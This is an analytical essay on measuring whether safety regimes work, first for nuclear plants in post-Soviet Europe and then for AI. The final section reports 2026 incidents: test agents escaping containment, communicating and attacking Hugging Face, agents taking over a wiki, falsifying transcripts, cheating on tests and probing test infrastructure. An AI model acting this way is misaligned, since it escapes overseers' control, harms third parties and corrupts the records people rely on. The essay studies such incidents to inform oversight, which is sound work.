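If reviews make plants safer, more reviewing should generally make them safer still, and a dose-response study looks for this pattern. The dose might be the number of missions a plant has hosted, the days reviewers spent there or the number of recommendations it completed. The researcher would need each plant's dose and safety record, and would have to assume that, without the extra reviewing, high-dose plants would have been about as safe as low-dose ones.

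The number of reviews and recommendations a plant receives would probably depend on how safe it already is. Suppose a weak plant receives 20 recommendations, which lower its rate from 16 to 12 precursors per 100 reactor-years, while a strong plant receives 5 and stays at 4. The recommendations helped, but in a simple comparison the plant with four times as many recommendations has three times as many precursors. A comparison could also overstate the benefit of reviews, because the managers most willing to host them may already be the most careful.

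Since 2006, French law has required a local commission to monitor each nuclear plant and inform the public about it. The commissions cannot enforce safety rules, and their annual budgets range from €5,000 to more than €190,000. *Evaluating the effect of local monitoring on nuclear safety* (Bizet, Bonev and Lévêque, 2017) used these budgets to measure how much local monitoring each plant received from 2008 to 2015.

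A local government might spend more on monitoring because its plant has had trouble, so Bizet and colleagues looked for budget changes unrelated to the plant. They used the difference between each local government's forecast revenue and its actual revenue. An unexpected shortfall or surplus can change a commission's budget, but there is little reason for it to affect a reactor in any other way. Economists call this an instrumental variable.

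Bizet and colleagues also had to separate changes in safety from changes in reporting. A plant manager may decide not to report a minor fault, but an automatic shutdown shows up immediately in the electricity supply. The researchers used these shutdowns and the plants' reliability to judge whether managers were taking more care, and the number of reported events to judge whether managers were being more open.

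An extra €2,000 a year for a commission made managers comply about 1% more with the reporting rules, but it did not significantly increase their care for safety. Someone who counted only reported events could have concluded that monitoring made plants more dangerous. *The effect of local monitoring on nuclear safety and compliance* (Bizet, Bonev and Leveque), a later version of the study with records going back to 1978, also found better compliance and "little or no direct effect on safety". WANO and OSART teams include experienced nuclear engineers and spend weeks inside the plant, so their reviews could well have a larger effect than a local commission's monitoring.

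*Uranium Triangle* reports another dose-response pattern, in which American reactors that had longer licence reviews were safer. Licensing took longer where state governments took part more, and from the 1970s more liberal states tended to intervene more. Some of the delay therefore had political causes, so the pattern is a little less likely to reflect only the quality of the reactors. A study of OSART would need a similar source of variation, such as a shortage of reviewers that postponed some missions for reasons unrelated to the plants.

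### Outcomes the regime should not affect

Researchers can also test a result by looking at an outcome that the regime could not affect. If that outcome improves as much as nuclear safety does, something else probably caused both improvements.

Suppose precursors fall by 40% at reviewed plants, and faults in the electrical generators, which the reviewers did not examine, fall by 35%. If better management would have reduced both by the same proportion, the reviews account for only the further drop in precursors from 65% to 60% of their original level, a reduction of about 8%. This comparison requires records of both kinds of event at the same plants. It depends on the assumption that the rival causes affect both equally and that the regime affects only the precursors.

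The assumption is hard to satisfy inside a nuclear plant. WANO teams look for ways to improve plant reliability as well as nuclear safety, so their advice may reduce generator faults too. The check would then subtract part of the regime's benefit and make the regime look less effective than it is.

Coal plants with the same owner as the reactors would be a better comparison, since no IAEA or WANO team reviews them. If they became more reliable at the same rate as the reactors, better management or commercial pressure could explain both improvements. But the national nuclear regulator does not inspect coal plants either, so if only the reactors improved, the cause could be either that regulator or the international regime.

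## Plant histories: upgrades and closures of Soviet-designed reactors

When there are too few plants for a statistical comparison, researchers can sometimes use a single plant's records to find out why it became safer. Social scientists call this process tracing. They follow a safety change back through work orders, licences and inspection reports to the decision that caused it, and ask whether the change would have happened anyway.

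Suppose a foreign review team recommends an extra cooling pump for a plant in 1991, the regulator cites that recommendation when ordering the pump in 1992, and the plant installs it in 1993. The team seems to have caused the change, unless the owner's 1989 budget already included the pump, in which case the team probably made little difference. If the owner had instead asked for the pump in 1989 and the finance ministry had refused, the review probably mattered a lot. Records of such budgets, requests and refusals can rule out explanations that event rates cannot separate. Engineers can then work out how much the pump lowers the risk without waiting for an accident.

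Central and eastern Europe after 1989 is a good place to try this, because outsiders had unusually strong influence over reactor safety there.

### The first foreign reviews

Ten first-generation VVER-440/230 reactors were running when the Soviet Union broke up: four at Kozloduy in Bulgaria, two at the Bohunice V1 plant in what is now Slovakia, and four in Russia. *The Limits of Conditionality* (Van Oudenaren, 2001) describes their main faults: they had no full containment building, little emergency cooling capacity, poor fire protection and too little separation between safety systems, and their steel pressure vessels were becoming brittle. Western experts also considered the RBMK, the Chernobyl type, high-risk. Lithuania had two at Ignalina.

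The IAEA began evaluating the VVER-440/230 in September 1990, after countries that operated Soviet-designed reactors asked for help, according to *Programs to Improve Nuclear Power Safety Around the World*. The agency published the results in February 1992 as *Ranking of safety issues for WWER-440 model 230 nuclear power plants*, which covers 98 issues, 60 in design and 38 in operation.

The reviews had their fastest effect at Kozloduy. After a visit in June 1991, the IAEA told the Bulgarian government that continuing to run the reactors in their present condition was imprudent. By November, Bulgaria had shut Units 1 and 2 for about a year of repairs and modifications. The IAEA had no power to order the shutdown, and the government agreed only reluctantly, which suggests that it would not have acted so soon without the visit. The European Union also promised aid that year, so the IAEA's advice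 was not the only influence.

### The upgrades at Bohunice V1

Bohunice V1, whose two reactors started up in 1978 and 1980, has the fullest records. IAEA teams visited in 1990 and 1991, recommended a comprehensive upgrade and questioned whether the plant should run for long. *Backfitting of Nuclear Power Plant Bohunice V1 in Slovakia* (Ferenc, 1999) reports that the Czechoslovak regulator used the recommendations of national and international missions to draw up 81 compulsory measures in 1991 and another 14 in 1992. The owner carried these out by the end of 1993, in a programme known as the Small Reconstruction.

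In 1994, the regulator of newly independent Slovakia ordered a larger upgrade. It set numerical targets and licensed the reactors for only one fuel cycle at a time, depending on progress. A consortium of the German company Siemens and VÚJE, a Slovak nuclear institute, did the work between 1996 and 2000. The table shows the main changes from both upgrades.

| Deficiency | Change |
|---|---|
| Emergency cooling could cope only with a break 32 mm wide | New pumps, in two independent systems, for breaks of at least 200 mm |
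| Pressure vessels were becoming brittle | Heat treatment to restore the steel |
| Fire caused 30% of the calculated core damage risk | Better fire protection, which cut this share to 2% |
| The reactor protection system lacked separation and backup | A digital system with two independent parts |
| Batteries lasted 30 minutes | Two-hour batteries, another diesel generator and a supply line from a hydroelectric plant |
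| Cooling water for safety equipment was vulnerable to earthquakes | Two separate, earthquake-resistant systems |

These documents also show how voluntary advice became compulsory. In its answers to other parties to the Convention on Nuclear Safety, the Slovak Republic (1999) said that IAEA standards generally have no legal status in Slovakia. But the regulator approved a list of standards for the upgrade that included 17 from the IAEA, 87 from Slovakia and 43 from Germany. By April 1999, the owner had resolved 43 of the 92 IAEA issues it planned to address at Unit 1, and 55 at Unit 2. In November 2000, an IAEA team concluded that the plant had appropriately addressed all the issues the agency had identified earlier.

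The convention cannot have required the second upgrade, because the regulator ordered it about two years before the convention came into force. But the convention's review process did produce useful information. When Austria asked whether anyone had measured the improvement in safety, Slovakia replied with the plant's calculated CDF at several dates. The table combines these values with the final figure, which comes from the national report of the Slovak Republic (2001).

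| State of Bohunice V1 | Calculated CDF per 10,000 reactor-years |
|---|---|
| July 1992 | 17 |
| After the Small Reconstruction, 1993 | 8.9 |
| May 1997 | 7.0 |
| May 1998 | 4.1 |
| After the second upgrade, 2000 | 0.26 |

The sources disagree about who paid for the first upgrade. The Slovak Republic lists 2 billion koruna ($67 million) for the first upgrade and 8.6 billion ($245 million) for the second as investments by the state utility, which raised money from profits and loans. Van Oudenaren writes that PHARE, the European Union's aid programme for the region, financed much of the first upgrade. Both accounts could be right if the utility's total includes grants. Grants for the first upgrade cannot account for most of the combined spending, because the second cost about four times as much.

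### How much safer, and would it have happened anyway?

The calculated CDF fell by a factor of 66, but as with other long-term comparisons, part of the fall may come from the models. VÚJE helped carry out the second upgrade and calculate its result. An earlier calculation for the planned upgrade, which assumed no new emergency procedures, gave a CDF of 2.6 per 10,000 reactor-years. The final figure was ten times lower, even though the plant was still developing those procedures. Later changes to the design may explain some of this gap.

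The final core damage frequency (CDF) also depends on the assumption that large pipes very rarely break. Large leaks from the cooling loops account for 38% of the calculated CDF. If they were ten times as frequent as the analysts assumed, the CDF would be 1.1 per 10,000, just above the regulator's limit of 1 per 10,000. For one pair of loops, the published figures imply that a large leak would damage the core about 84% of the time.

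Some of the improvement does not depend on such models. In 1994 tests, the sealed rooms around each reactor (the confinement) leaked more than 250% of their air volume a day. By 2000, the rates had fallen to about 55% at one reactor and 42% at the other. Lower leakage would reduce the radioactive release after an accident but does not affect core damage frequency (CDF).

The heads of western Europe's nuclear regulators also found a large improvement. WENRA's *Nuclear safety in EU candidate countries* (2000) avoids comparing calculated risks because the available studies differed in depth and quality. It describes the upgrades at V1 as significant but leaves open whether the confinement could cope with a break in the largest pipes. The regulators expected V1 to become about as safe as western European reactors of the same age if the owner could solve that problem.

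The owner would almost certainly have made some improvements without foreign reviewers. Ferenc counts more than 1,200 design changes at the plant, beginning as soon as the reactors started up. But in July 1992 the calculated CDF was still about 17 times the average for American reactors in the mid-1990s, and the regulator issued its long lists of compulsory measures only after the expert missions. It therefore seems likely that the missions made the upgrades larger or earlier, although some missions were national and the records do not separate their influence from the IAEA's.

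The size of the effect depends on what would have happened without outside influence. If the owner would have completed the second upgrade five years later, outside influence reduced the CDF from 8.9 to 0.26 per 10,000 over ten reactor-years, preventing about 0.009 core damage events on average. If the reactors would have stayed in their 1992 condition, it prevented about 0.023 events on average from 2001 until they closed. Either would be a substantial improvement for one plant.

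### Aid in exchange for closure

Western governments did not want these upgrades to keep the oldest reactors running indefinitely. In 1993, at the G7's request, the European Bank for Reconstruction and Development (EBRD) set up the Nuclear Safety Account, which offered grants for urgent improvements in exchange for promises to close the reactors.

In June 1993, Bulgaria accepted 24 million ECU (the forerunner of the euro) and promised to close Kozloduy 1 and 2 by the end of 1997 and Kozloduy 3 and 4 a year later. The short-term upgrade programme for the four reactors cost 125 million ECU, of which foreign donors paid 54%. Bulgaria carried out the upgrades but kept the reactors running, and in 1998 the EBRD agreed to postpone the closures.

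The same approach failed in Slovakia and Lithuania. In 1995, the EBRD offered Slovakia a loan to finish two newer reactors at Mochovce if it closed Bohunice V1 by 2000. Slovakia rejected the terms and found other financing. In 1994, Lithuania accepted a grant of 33 million ECU and agreed not to run the Ignalina reactors beyond the life of their original pressure tubes, but it later refused to rule out replacing the tubes.

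Van Oudenaren explains why the money had so little influence over closure. Donors wanted quick safety improvements, so they paid early and had no further instalments to withhold. The upgrades also encouraged utilities to invest their own money, which they could recover only by running the reactors for longer. A Greenpeace anti-nuclear campaigner complained to RFE/RL (2000) that governments used Western-funded upgrades to argue that their plants were safe.

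Running an upgraded reactor for longer does not necessarily cancel the benefit of the upgrade. It would if the upgrade halved the annual risk and the owner then ran the reactor for twice as long. But based on its calculated core damage frequency, Bohunice V1 would have had to run for 66 years after its upgrades to accumulate as much risk as it did in one year in its 1992 condition.

Money had more effect when it paid for a specific task. In October 1995, Bulgaria restarted Kozloduy 1 even though G7 ambassadors had asked it to test the brittle pressure vessel first. The European Commission then offered about 10.9 million ECU to cover the tests and fuel for replacement electricity. Bulgaria shut the reactor in May 1996 and let contractors cut samples from the vessel. The steel was in better condition than many experts had expected, and the reactor restarted in January 1997. Bulgaria refused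 to test the vessel before the payment and agreed afterwards, which is fairly strong evidence that the payment made a difference.

### Closure as a condition of EU membership

The prospect of European Union membership gave Western governments much more leverage than grants had. In December 1998, the EU agreed to use accession to press for the closure of the oldest Soviet-designed reactors, according to a British government statement in Hansard (1999). In September 1999, just before the European Commission was due to recommend which countries could begin negotiations, Slovakia agreed to close the two V1 reactors in 2006 and 2008. Lithuania promised the same month to close Ignalina 1 by 2005.

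Bulgaria held out longer. On 13 October 1999, Commission President Romano Prodi said that talks with the country should not begin until it set an acceptable closure date for Kozloduy 1 to 4, as Nuclear Engineering International reported. Bulgaria agreed to a timetable in late November.

Three governments that had resisted closure for years gave way within about three months, when their place in the negotiations was at stake. Domestic politics also contributed in Slovakia, where a more pro-Western government had come to power in 1998 and forecasts of electricity demand had fallen. These changes do not explain why Lithuania and Bulgaria gave way at the same time.

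The histories of reactors of the same design in Russia and Armenia support this conclusion. Neither country was seeking EU membership, and World Nuclear Association's *Early Soviet Reactors and EU Accession* gave expected closure dates of 2016 to 2019 for their remaining VVER-440/230s. However, Germany closed four at Greifswald in 1990 without any accession terms, so EU membership was not the only possible reason to close reactors of this design.

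Slovakia and Lithuania also kept their promises after they joined the EU in 2004, when the EU had lost its main leverage. Van Oudenaren had warned in 2001 that it was unclear how the EU could enforce closure once these countries had joined. Slovakia closed V1's two reactors at the end of 2006 and 2008. Lithuania closed its second reactor in 2009, in line with its accession commitments, according to EBRD's *Last spent nuclear fuel removed from reactors at Ignalina*. Bulgaria closed Kozloduy 1 and 2 at the end of 2002 and the other two units at the end of 2006. BTA's *Bulgaria Agrees to Decommission Kozloduy Units 3, 4* explains that Bulgaria's 2005 accession treaty explicitly committed the country to closing units 3 and 4.

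These closures are strong evidence that binding terms can work when a government badly wants what it gets in return. They are weaker evidence that the international safety regime worked, because the incentive was EU membership, and the IAEA's peer reviews and the Convention on Nuclear Safety offer nothing comparable.

### Were the closures necessary?

The IAEA's advice sometimes helped opponents of closure. In 2002, its experts visited Kozloduy 3 and 4 after a large upgrade and found that design and operational safety now matched the improvements at plants of a similar age (IAEA, 2002). Bulgaria hoped this would persuade the European Commission to drop its demand for closure (Cronin, 2002), but the Commission's terms prevailed.

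WENRA had concluded in 2000 that Kozloduy 1 to 4 were not acceptably safe. The two verdicts are compatible, because the upgrade continued until 2002 and WENRA was comparing the reactors with western European ones. It objected more strongly to Ignalina, which it said could not realistically reach the western European level.

The closure of Bohunice V1 is harder to defend on safety grounds. After the upgrades, Slovakia's regulator licensed both reactors for another ten years, but Nuclear Engineering International reported that this did not affect the government's decision to close them. The European Nuclear Society complains that the EU pushed Slovakia into closure "without any technical substantiation".

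The new licences would have allowed roughly eight more reactor-years of operation. At the final calculated CDF, closing the plant early prevented an average of about 0.0002 core damage events. That is about a hundredth of the number the upgrades prevented, assuming the reactors would otherwise have stayed in their 1992 condition. A safety argument for early closure has to rest on doubt about the calculated CDF or concern about how much radioactivity the confinement would release after an accident. Both are reasonable, given the unresolved question about large pipe breaks.

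### Why the results may not apply elsewhere

These countries had reactors with serious, well-known faults, needed money and wanted to join the EU. A wealthy state with an established regulator can usually pay for its own upgrades and has probably already found the worst faults. The calculated risk at Bohunice V1 fell by much more than the average American reactor's entire calculated risk in the mid-1990s. The EU also cannot demand closures from France or the United States as a condition of joining.

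Peer review might still help such countries, because foreign experts can notice faults that local staff miss. At V1, however, it took a capable regulator to turn their recommendations into orders. WENRA judged Slovakia's regulatory system comparable with western European practice, but found that Bulgaria's regulator lacked independence and resources. It also judged work at Kozloduy at least three years behind that at Bohunice, although money was part of the reason.

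Process tracing can support a claim that reviewers helped make V1 safer, but it cannot measure the regime's average effect on the world's reactors. Bohunice V1, Kozloduy 1 to 4 and Ignalina had only eight reactors in total, and they are interesting because outside pressure on them was so strong. The entire calculated improvement at V1, spread over a world fleet of about 430 reactors, would lower the average core damage frequency by only 0.08 per 10,000 reactor-years. A worldwide estimate would need histories from a random sample of plants, including those where reviewers came and nothing changed.

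## Judging AI safety regimes when catastrophes are rare

Governments and companies are now writing safety rules for artificial intelligence (AI), and many people will judge those rules by whether a catastrophe happens. Much of the worry concerns agents, programs that use an AI model to carry out tasks by themselves, such as writing software or operating websites. If a country passes an AI safety law and no catastrophe happens in the next four years, the nuclear record suggests that this would be weak evidence that the law worked. It would be even weaker evidence for AI than for nuclear power.

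### What four quiet years would show

If catastrophes happen at a constant rate of λ a year, the chance of none in n years is e^(−λn). This falls to 5% when λn is about 3, so the 95% upper bound on the rate is

λ ≈ 3/n

Four years without a catastrophe therefore rule out only rates above 0.75 catastrophes a year. At that rate, the chance of a catastrophe in any given year would be 53%. Lowering the bound to 0.01 a year would take 300 years without a catastrophe.

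The same four years are almost no evidence of the law's effect. Suppose the chance of a catastrophe is 2% a year without the law and 1% with it. The chance of no catastrophe in four years is then 92% without the law and 96% with it. Someone who gave the law a 50% chance of having halved the risk should raise that to 51%. A catastrophe in those years would be stronger evidence, because it is about twice as likely if the law did nothing, but it would lower the 50% only to 34%. The arithmetic is the same for a treaty or a company's safety policy. If five companies followed five different policies and none had a catastrophe, their records would give no basis for ranking the policies.

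The bound also assumes a constant rate, which is hard to believe for AI. About half of the world's reactors have been running since 1986 or earlier, but the *Frontier Hazard Tracker*, a public series of tests by the AI security company Gray Swan, lists five new models dated between 10 and 18 November 2026. If a developer replaces its model every six months, the current model's own record covers at most half a year, and the bound is at least six catastrophes a year.

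Older models' records help only if we know how the risk is changing. If it doubles every year, four years without a catastrophe limit the expected number in the fifth year to 3.2, which is too high to be useful. Twenty such years would lower the limit only to 3.0, because most of the risk always falls in the latest years. If the risk instead halves every year, four years without a catastrophe give a limit of 0.1 for the fifth. The assumed trend changes the limit 32-fold, and a record with no catastrophes cannot show which trend is right.

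Counting in smaller units does not help. A billion agent runs without a catastrophe would give an upper bound of three catastrophes per billion runs. If there are a billion runs a year worldwide, that bound is still three catastrophes a year.

### How AI differs from nuclear power

| | Nuclear power | AI |
|---|---|---|
| Unit of exposure | Reactor-years, with a public IAEA tally | No agreed unit; runs, users and hours are all possible |
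| Similarity between systems | Designs vary, but each reactor runs for decades | Copies of a model are identical, but new models soon replace them |
| Independence of failures | Fairly good between sites, poor within one | Copies share the same flaws and may communicate |
| Risk model | Plant models based on component failure rates | No established equivalent |
| Who holds incident data | Operators, regulators and mostly closed international databases | Mainly the developers |

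The number of agent runs is a poor measure of exposure unless each run is recorded with what the agent could do. A run by an agent that can only look up recipes counts the same as a run by one that can change a company's servers, though only the second agent could do much damage.

Pooling different models is also risky. *OpenAI and Anthropic Agents Cheat Far Less Than Rivals* (Faisal, 2026) reports that in Gray Swan's tests, agents cheated in 0.8% of runs with the best model and 62.8% with the worst. Those rates differ by a factor of almost 80, compared with 20 for the calculated core damage frequencies of American boiling-water reactors. An average over these models would describe few of them, though cheating on a test is very different from causing a catastrophe.

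An incident in July 2026 shows how strongly failures can depend on one another. AI models that OpenAI was testing escaped its control and attacked Hugging Face, another AI company (Forlini, 2026, *OpenAI, independent firms publish reports on rogue AI attack on Hugging Face*). OpenAI had launched tens of thousands of agents and intended to keep them isolated from one another. *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026), by METR, a research group that evaluates AI models, reports that about 1,200 of them found a way to communicate and about 700 joined the attack. An analyst could count this as one failure or 700, whereas the same choice at Fukushima changed the count only from one to three.

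### Calculating AI risk

Wisakanto, Rogero and colleagues (2025), in *Adapting Probabilistic Risk Assessment for AI*, propose a version of the nuclear industry's probabilistic safety assessment for general-purpose AI. Assessors go through a system's capabilities, knowledge and access to tools, and write scenarios in which each could lead to harm. They then break each scenario into steps and estimate the probability of each step. In a simplified case, the probability of harm is

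P(capability exists) × P(misuse, if it exists) × P(harm, if misused)

With made-up values of 0.5, 0.3 and 0.01, this comes to 0.0015, or about 1 in 700. Test results can inform individual steps. For example, if testers get past a safety filter in 30% of attempts, that is partial evidence of how easily a real attacker could. Assessors then place the scenario in one of nine likelihood levels and one of six severity levels, and a table converts the pair into a risk level from 0 to 9.

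These levels are too coarse to measure most regime effects. If a likelihood level covers a factor of ten, halving the risk would move a scenario to a lower level only about 30% of the time. The summary also reports the highest risk level among the scenarios, whereas a nuclear CDF adds up the frequencies of all the paths to core damage. A rule that eliminated nine of ten equally dangerous scenarios would cut the total risk by 90% but leave the highest level unchanged. Wisakanto and colleagues chose the maximum so that averaging would not hide the worst scenario, which makes sense for deciding what to fix first.

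A more basic objection is that engineers cannot divide a modern AI model into parts with known failure rates, as they can a cooling system. Wisakanto and colleagues accept this, and compare assessing an AI system to modelling a control system that could rewrite its own logic while running. An AI system may also fail in a way that nobody included in the event tree. Assessors therefore rely heavily on judgement, and nobody can check their estimates for events that have never happened. Wisakanto and colleagues add that assessors may fixate on the examples they are given, lack access to details of commercial systems, or have incentives that bias their results.

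The tenfold gap between Japanese and American CDFs is a reason to take these objections seriously. It arose even though nuclear analysts in both countries have decades of data on pumps and valves, and AI analysts have no comparable data.

Wisakanto and colleagues reply that rough estimates with written reasons are better than unexamined intuition. They argue that even a very uncertain estimate that puts the probability of a global catastrophe below 1% can justify precautions. This is a good argument for using the method to make decisions, but a weaker one for using it to show that a regime worked.

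The method might still measure changes if assessors kept the scenarios fixed and updated only the test data, as NEI did with its models of American reactors. If the success rate against the safety filter fell from 30% to 3%, the scenario's probability would fall tenfold, whatever the probabilities of the other steps, as long as they stayed the same.

### Incidents as precursors

Accident precursors at American reactors are informative because operators must report them, the number of reactor-years is public, and the NRC calculates how close each precursor came to core damage. AI developers also have many incidents short of a catastrophe, but no source of AI data yet has all three features.

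Company disclosures are the most obvious source of evidence, but their main weakness is that companies may not disclose an incident until others report it. In September 2026, OpenAI confirmed only after a Reuters report that its agents had taken over a German wiki for software developers (Fortune, 2026). Outside researchers pieced the story together. SiliconANGLE's *OpenAI to set misalignment disclosure rules after agents took over a wiki* (2026) reports that the wiki had received about 20 edits in the decade before the agents made roughly 17,000 posts. Engadget's *OpenAI responds after report exposed another incident* quotes OpenAI's explanation that the incident was "similar to the ones we'd shared" before.

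That may be a reasonable rule for telling the public what kinds of failure occur, but if a company publishes one example of each kind, the number of disclosures measures the variety of its incidents, not how often they happen. OpenAI said that the industry lacked a standard for such disclosures and promised to publish a framework.

People outside the company can fill some of the gap. Epoch AI's *AI agents attempted exploits on our website* describes three events in October 2026 in which agents from another organisation's safety evaluation probed Epoch AI's site and impersonated staff. The OECD runs a public monitor of AI incidents based on news reports, and *OpenAI Investigates AI Agents Escaping Containment and Causing Security Breaches* (2026) is a typical entry. Such a monitor can include only what journalists find. The activity on the German wiki went back to mid-May, so a count based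 on the news would not have included it for more than three months.

METR's investigation of the Hugging Face incident went much deeper than any press report. Three researchers spent six days at OpenAI and analysed about 1,300 transcripts, which are records of the agents' actions and reasoning. But OpenAI set the dates they could examine and could redact non-public information. METR took no payment but accepted free computing credits. It acknowledges that some of its judgement calls reflected a wish not to discourage companies from inviting investigators again. The IAEA's plant reviewers face a similar problem because they also depend on invitations.

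METR also found that AI agents had falsified parts of about 7% of the transcripts it evaluated, though only on a small scale. Nuclear regulators do not have this problem, because reactor equipment does not alter its own records.

The closest AI equivalent of a conditional core damage probability is the severity grading in METR's *Documented AI Agent Incidents*. The list contains 18 incidents from METR's own tests, 24 that were already public and two that companies shared anonymously. It highlights those that came close to the severity needed for a minimal "rogue deployment", meaning agents that keep running without permission. The grades are not probabilities, however, and the list is incomplete. According to The Decoder, METR has also proposed that companies log incidents systematically and let independent researchers investigate or review the worst ones.

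Counts of AI incidents depend heavily on how an incident is defined, as counts of core melts do. *AI Agents Are Not Going "Rogue"* (Moody, 2026) counts three major incidents of agents escaping their test environments. OraCore's *Rogue AI Incidents 2025–2026* describes a study by the Centre for Long-Term Resilience, a British think tank, that found 698 incidents in about 180,000 transcripts that users had shared on X. The number rose 4.9-fold in six months. Agents may have become less reliable, but people may also have used them more or become more willing to post about the agents' failures.

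The EU's AI Act requires developers of the most capable general-purpose models to report serious incidents to the European Commission's AI Office, and a 2025 California law requires large developers to report critical safety incidents to a state agency. The EU law defines a serious incident mainly by the harm it caused, such as a death or the disruption of critical infrastructure. Reports under that definition can leave out near misses, so they will resemble an accident record more than a list of precursors.

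Public tests solve the denominator problem, since the testers know how many runs they made. Testers can also detect a fall in cheating from 8% to 4% with 80% power using only about 550 independent runs before a change and 550 after it. The comparable test for core melts needed 80,000 reactor-years.

But the results depend on how testers look for cheating. *Every Model Cheats* (Kouremetis, 2026) audited 1,518 runs by 22 models on cybersecurity tasks and found that 37.1% of the passes under normal instructions involved cheating. An earlier audit by NIST, the US standards agency, had found cheating in 0.3% of logs from Cybench, a set of cybersecurity tasks. Part of the gap arises because the 37.1% figure counts only passes. Cheated passes were 15.4% of all runs under normal instructions, which is still about 50 times NIST's rate. NIST warns that its figures show what its tool detected and should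 not be read as absolute rates. The UK government's AI Security Institute likewise calls its cheating rates lower bounds.

Cheating may also become more serious even as it becomes less frequent. Kouremetis found that stern warnings cut the overall rate of cheating from 33.0% to 8.5%, but the remaining cheating shifted from searching the web towards probing the test infrastructure. As with nuclear precursors, the count can fall much more than the danger. Some models can also recognise a test and change their behaviour, so good results may not carry over to real use.

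Tests are also not always separate from real use. Stokel-Walker reports in *Anthropic and OpenAI AI agents showed signs of deception during safety tests* that agents took unauthorised actions online during a British government evaluation.

| Source | Denominator | Severity scale | Independent access |
|---|---|---|---|
| Company disclosures | None | No common one | No |
| METR's Hugging Face investigation | Partial: "tens of thousands" of agents | Not needed for a single incident | Partial: OpenAI set the scope |
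| METR's incident list | None | Yes | Partial: two incidents came privately from companies |
| Legally required reports | None, unless developers also report use | A threshold, not a scale | Regulators |
| OECD monitor | None | Only "incident" or "hazard" | Only to news reports |
| Gray Swan's cheating test | Test runs | None: a run counts as cheating or not | Yes, but the test items are private |
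| UK AISI's cheating analysis | Test runs | None: same yes-or-no label | Yes, as a government tester |

### Acting early or waiting for evidence

The *International AI Safety Report*, which a large group of experts writes for governments, describes an "evidence dilemma". According to the law firm Wiggin's summary, AI advances quickly while evidence about its risks emerges slowly. Governments can act on limited evidence and perhaps hold back innovation, or wait for better evidence and perhaps act too late. The report does not recommend particular policies.

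The case for waiting is that early rules may be expensive and address the wrong danger. Rules tied to particular tests may also become outdated quickly, because models reach human-level scores on some new tests within months, as Wisakanto and colleagues note. Nuclear history offers some support for waiting, because most of the fall in core-melt rates came before most of the international regime existed. The incidents of 2026 can also look reassuring, because METR says none of those on its list involved agents effectively disabling monitors or erasing evidence, so routine monitoring could have caught them all.

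Supporters of early action answer that there may be no evidence until a catastrophe happens. Wisakanto and colleagues warn that demanding too much evidence before regulating can lead governments to neglect serious risks. By the time researchers have measured the harm from one generation of models, developers may have replaced those models. Routine monitoring can also catch incidents only where companies use it.

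The strongest argument against simply waiting for evidence is that someone has to collect it. The public learned about the German wiki because outsiders reconstructed deleted pages, which they might easily not have done. People who want evidence before accepting burdensome limits on AI therefore have a good reason to support incident reporting now. Reporting has drawbacks too, including the risk of exposing trade secrets or security weaknesses, but they are probably much smaller than those of restricting development. Reporting confidentially to a regulator would reduce these drawbacks but make the regime harder for outsiders to check.

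### What to record before a regime begins

To measure a regime's effect, researchers will need three numbers from before it starts: how many incidents were recorded, how much the systems were used, and what share of incidents was detected. Suppose a company records 40 incidents in the year before a law and 60 in the year after. Over the same period, its agents go from 10 million runs a year to 30 million, and better monitoring raises the share of incidents detected from 25% to 50%. The true number of incidents has fallen from 160 to 120, and the rate from 16 to 4 per million runs. A researcher who had only the recorded counts would see a 50% rise in incidents, even though the true rate fell by three quarters.

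Companies can estimate the share of incidents their monitoring detects by having auditors examine a random sample of runs and count how many of the incidents they find had already triggered an alarm. Companies could stage incidents that are too rare to appear in a sample and check whether the monitoring detects them. They should record runs separately by what the AI agent could do, such as reach the internet or change the company's own systems. They should also rate incidents on a fixed severity scale, because a law might prevent many trivial incidents and no serious ones.

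Definitions will change as people learn more. When the NRC widened its definition of a precursor in 2001, it had to restart its trend analysis. AI companies could avoid this by keeping their logs, so that researchers can apply a new definition to old incidents.

AI has one large advantage over nuclear power in judging whether safety rules worked. A developer that keeps its old models can run newly developed tests on them, whereas nobody can go back and test the reactors of 1985. Researchers could therefore recreate part of the baseline from before a law took effect, as long as the developer also kept the software and safeguards that surrounded the models. They could not recreate incidents from real use that nobody logged.

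Even with a good baseline, researchers could tell only that the rate had changed, so they would also need evidence about the cause. Regulators could apply a rule to different developers at different dates, ideally assigned at random, but there are few leading developers, and a change one makes to comply with one country's law may affect users everywhere. Histories of individual companies may therefore be more useful. If developers gave a regulator their safety plans and budgets before a rule was announced, researchers could later see which measures were already planned. Companies that expected this comparison might adjust their plans, so internal documents written for other purposes would be better evidence.
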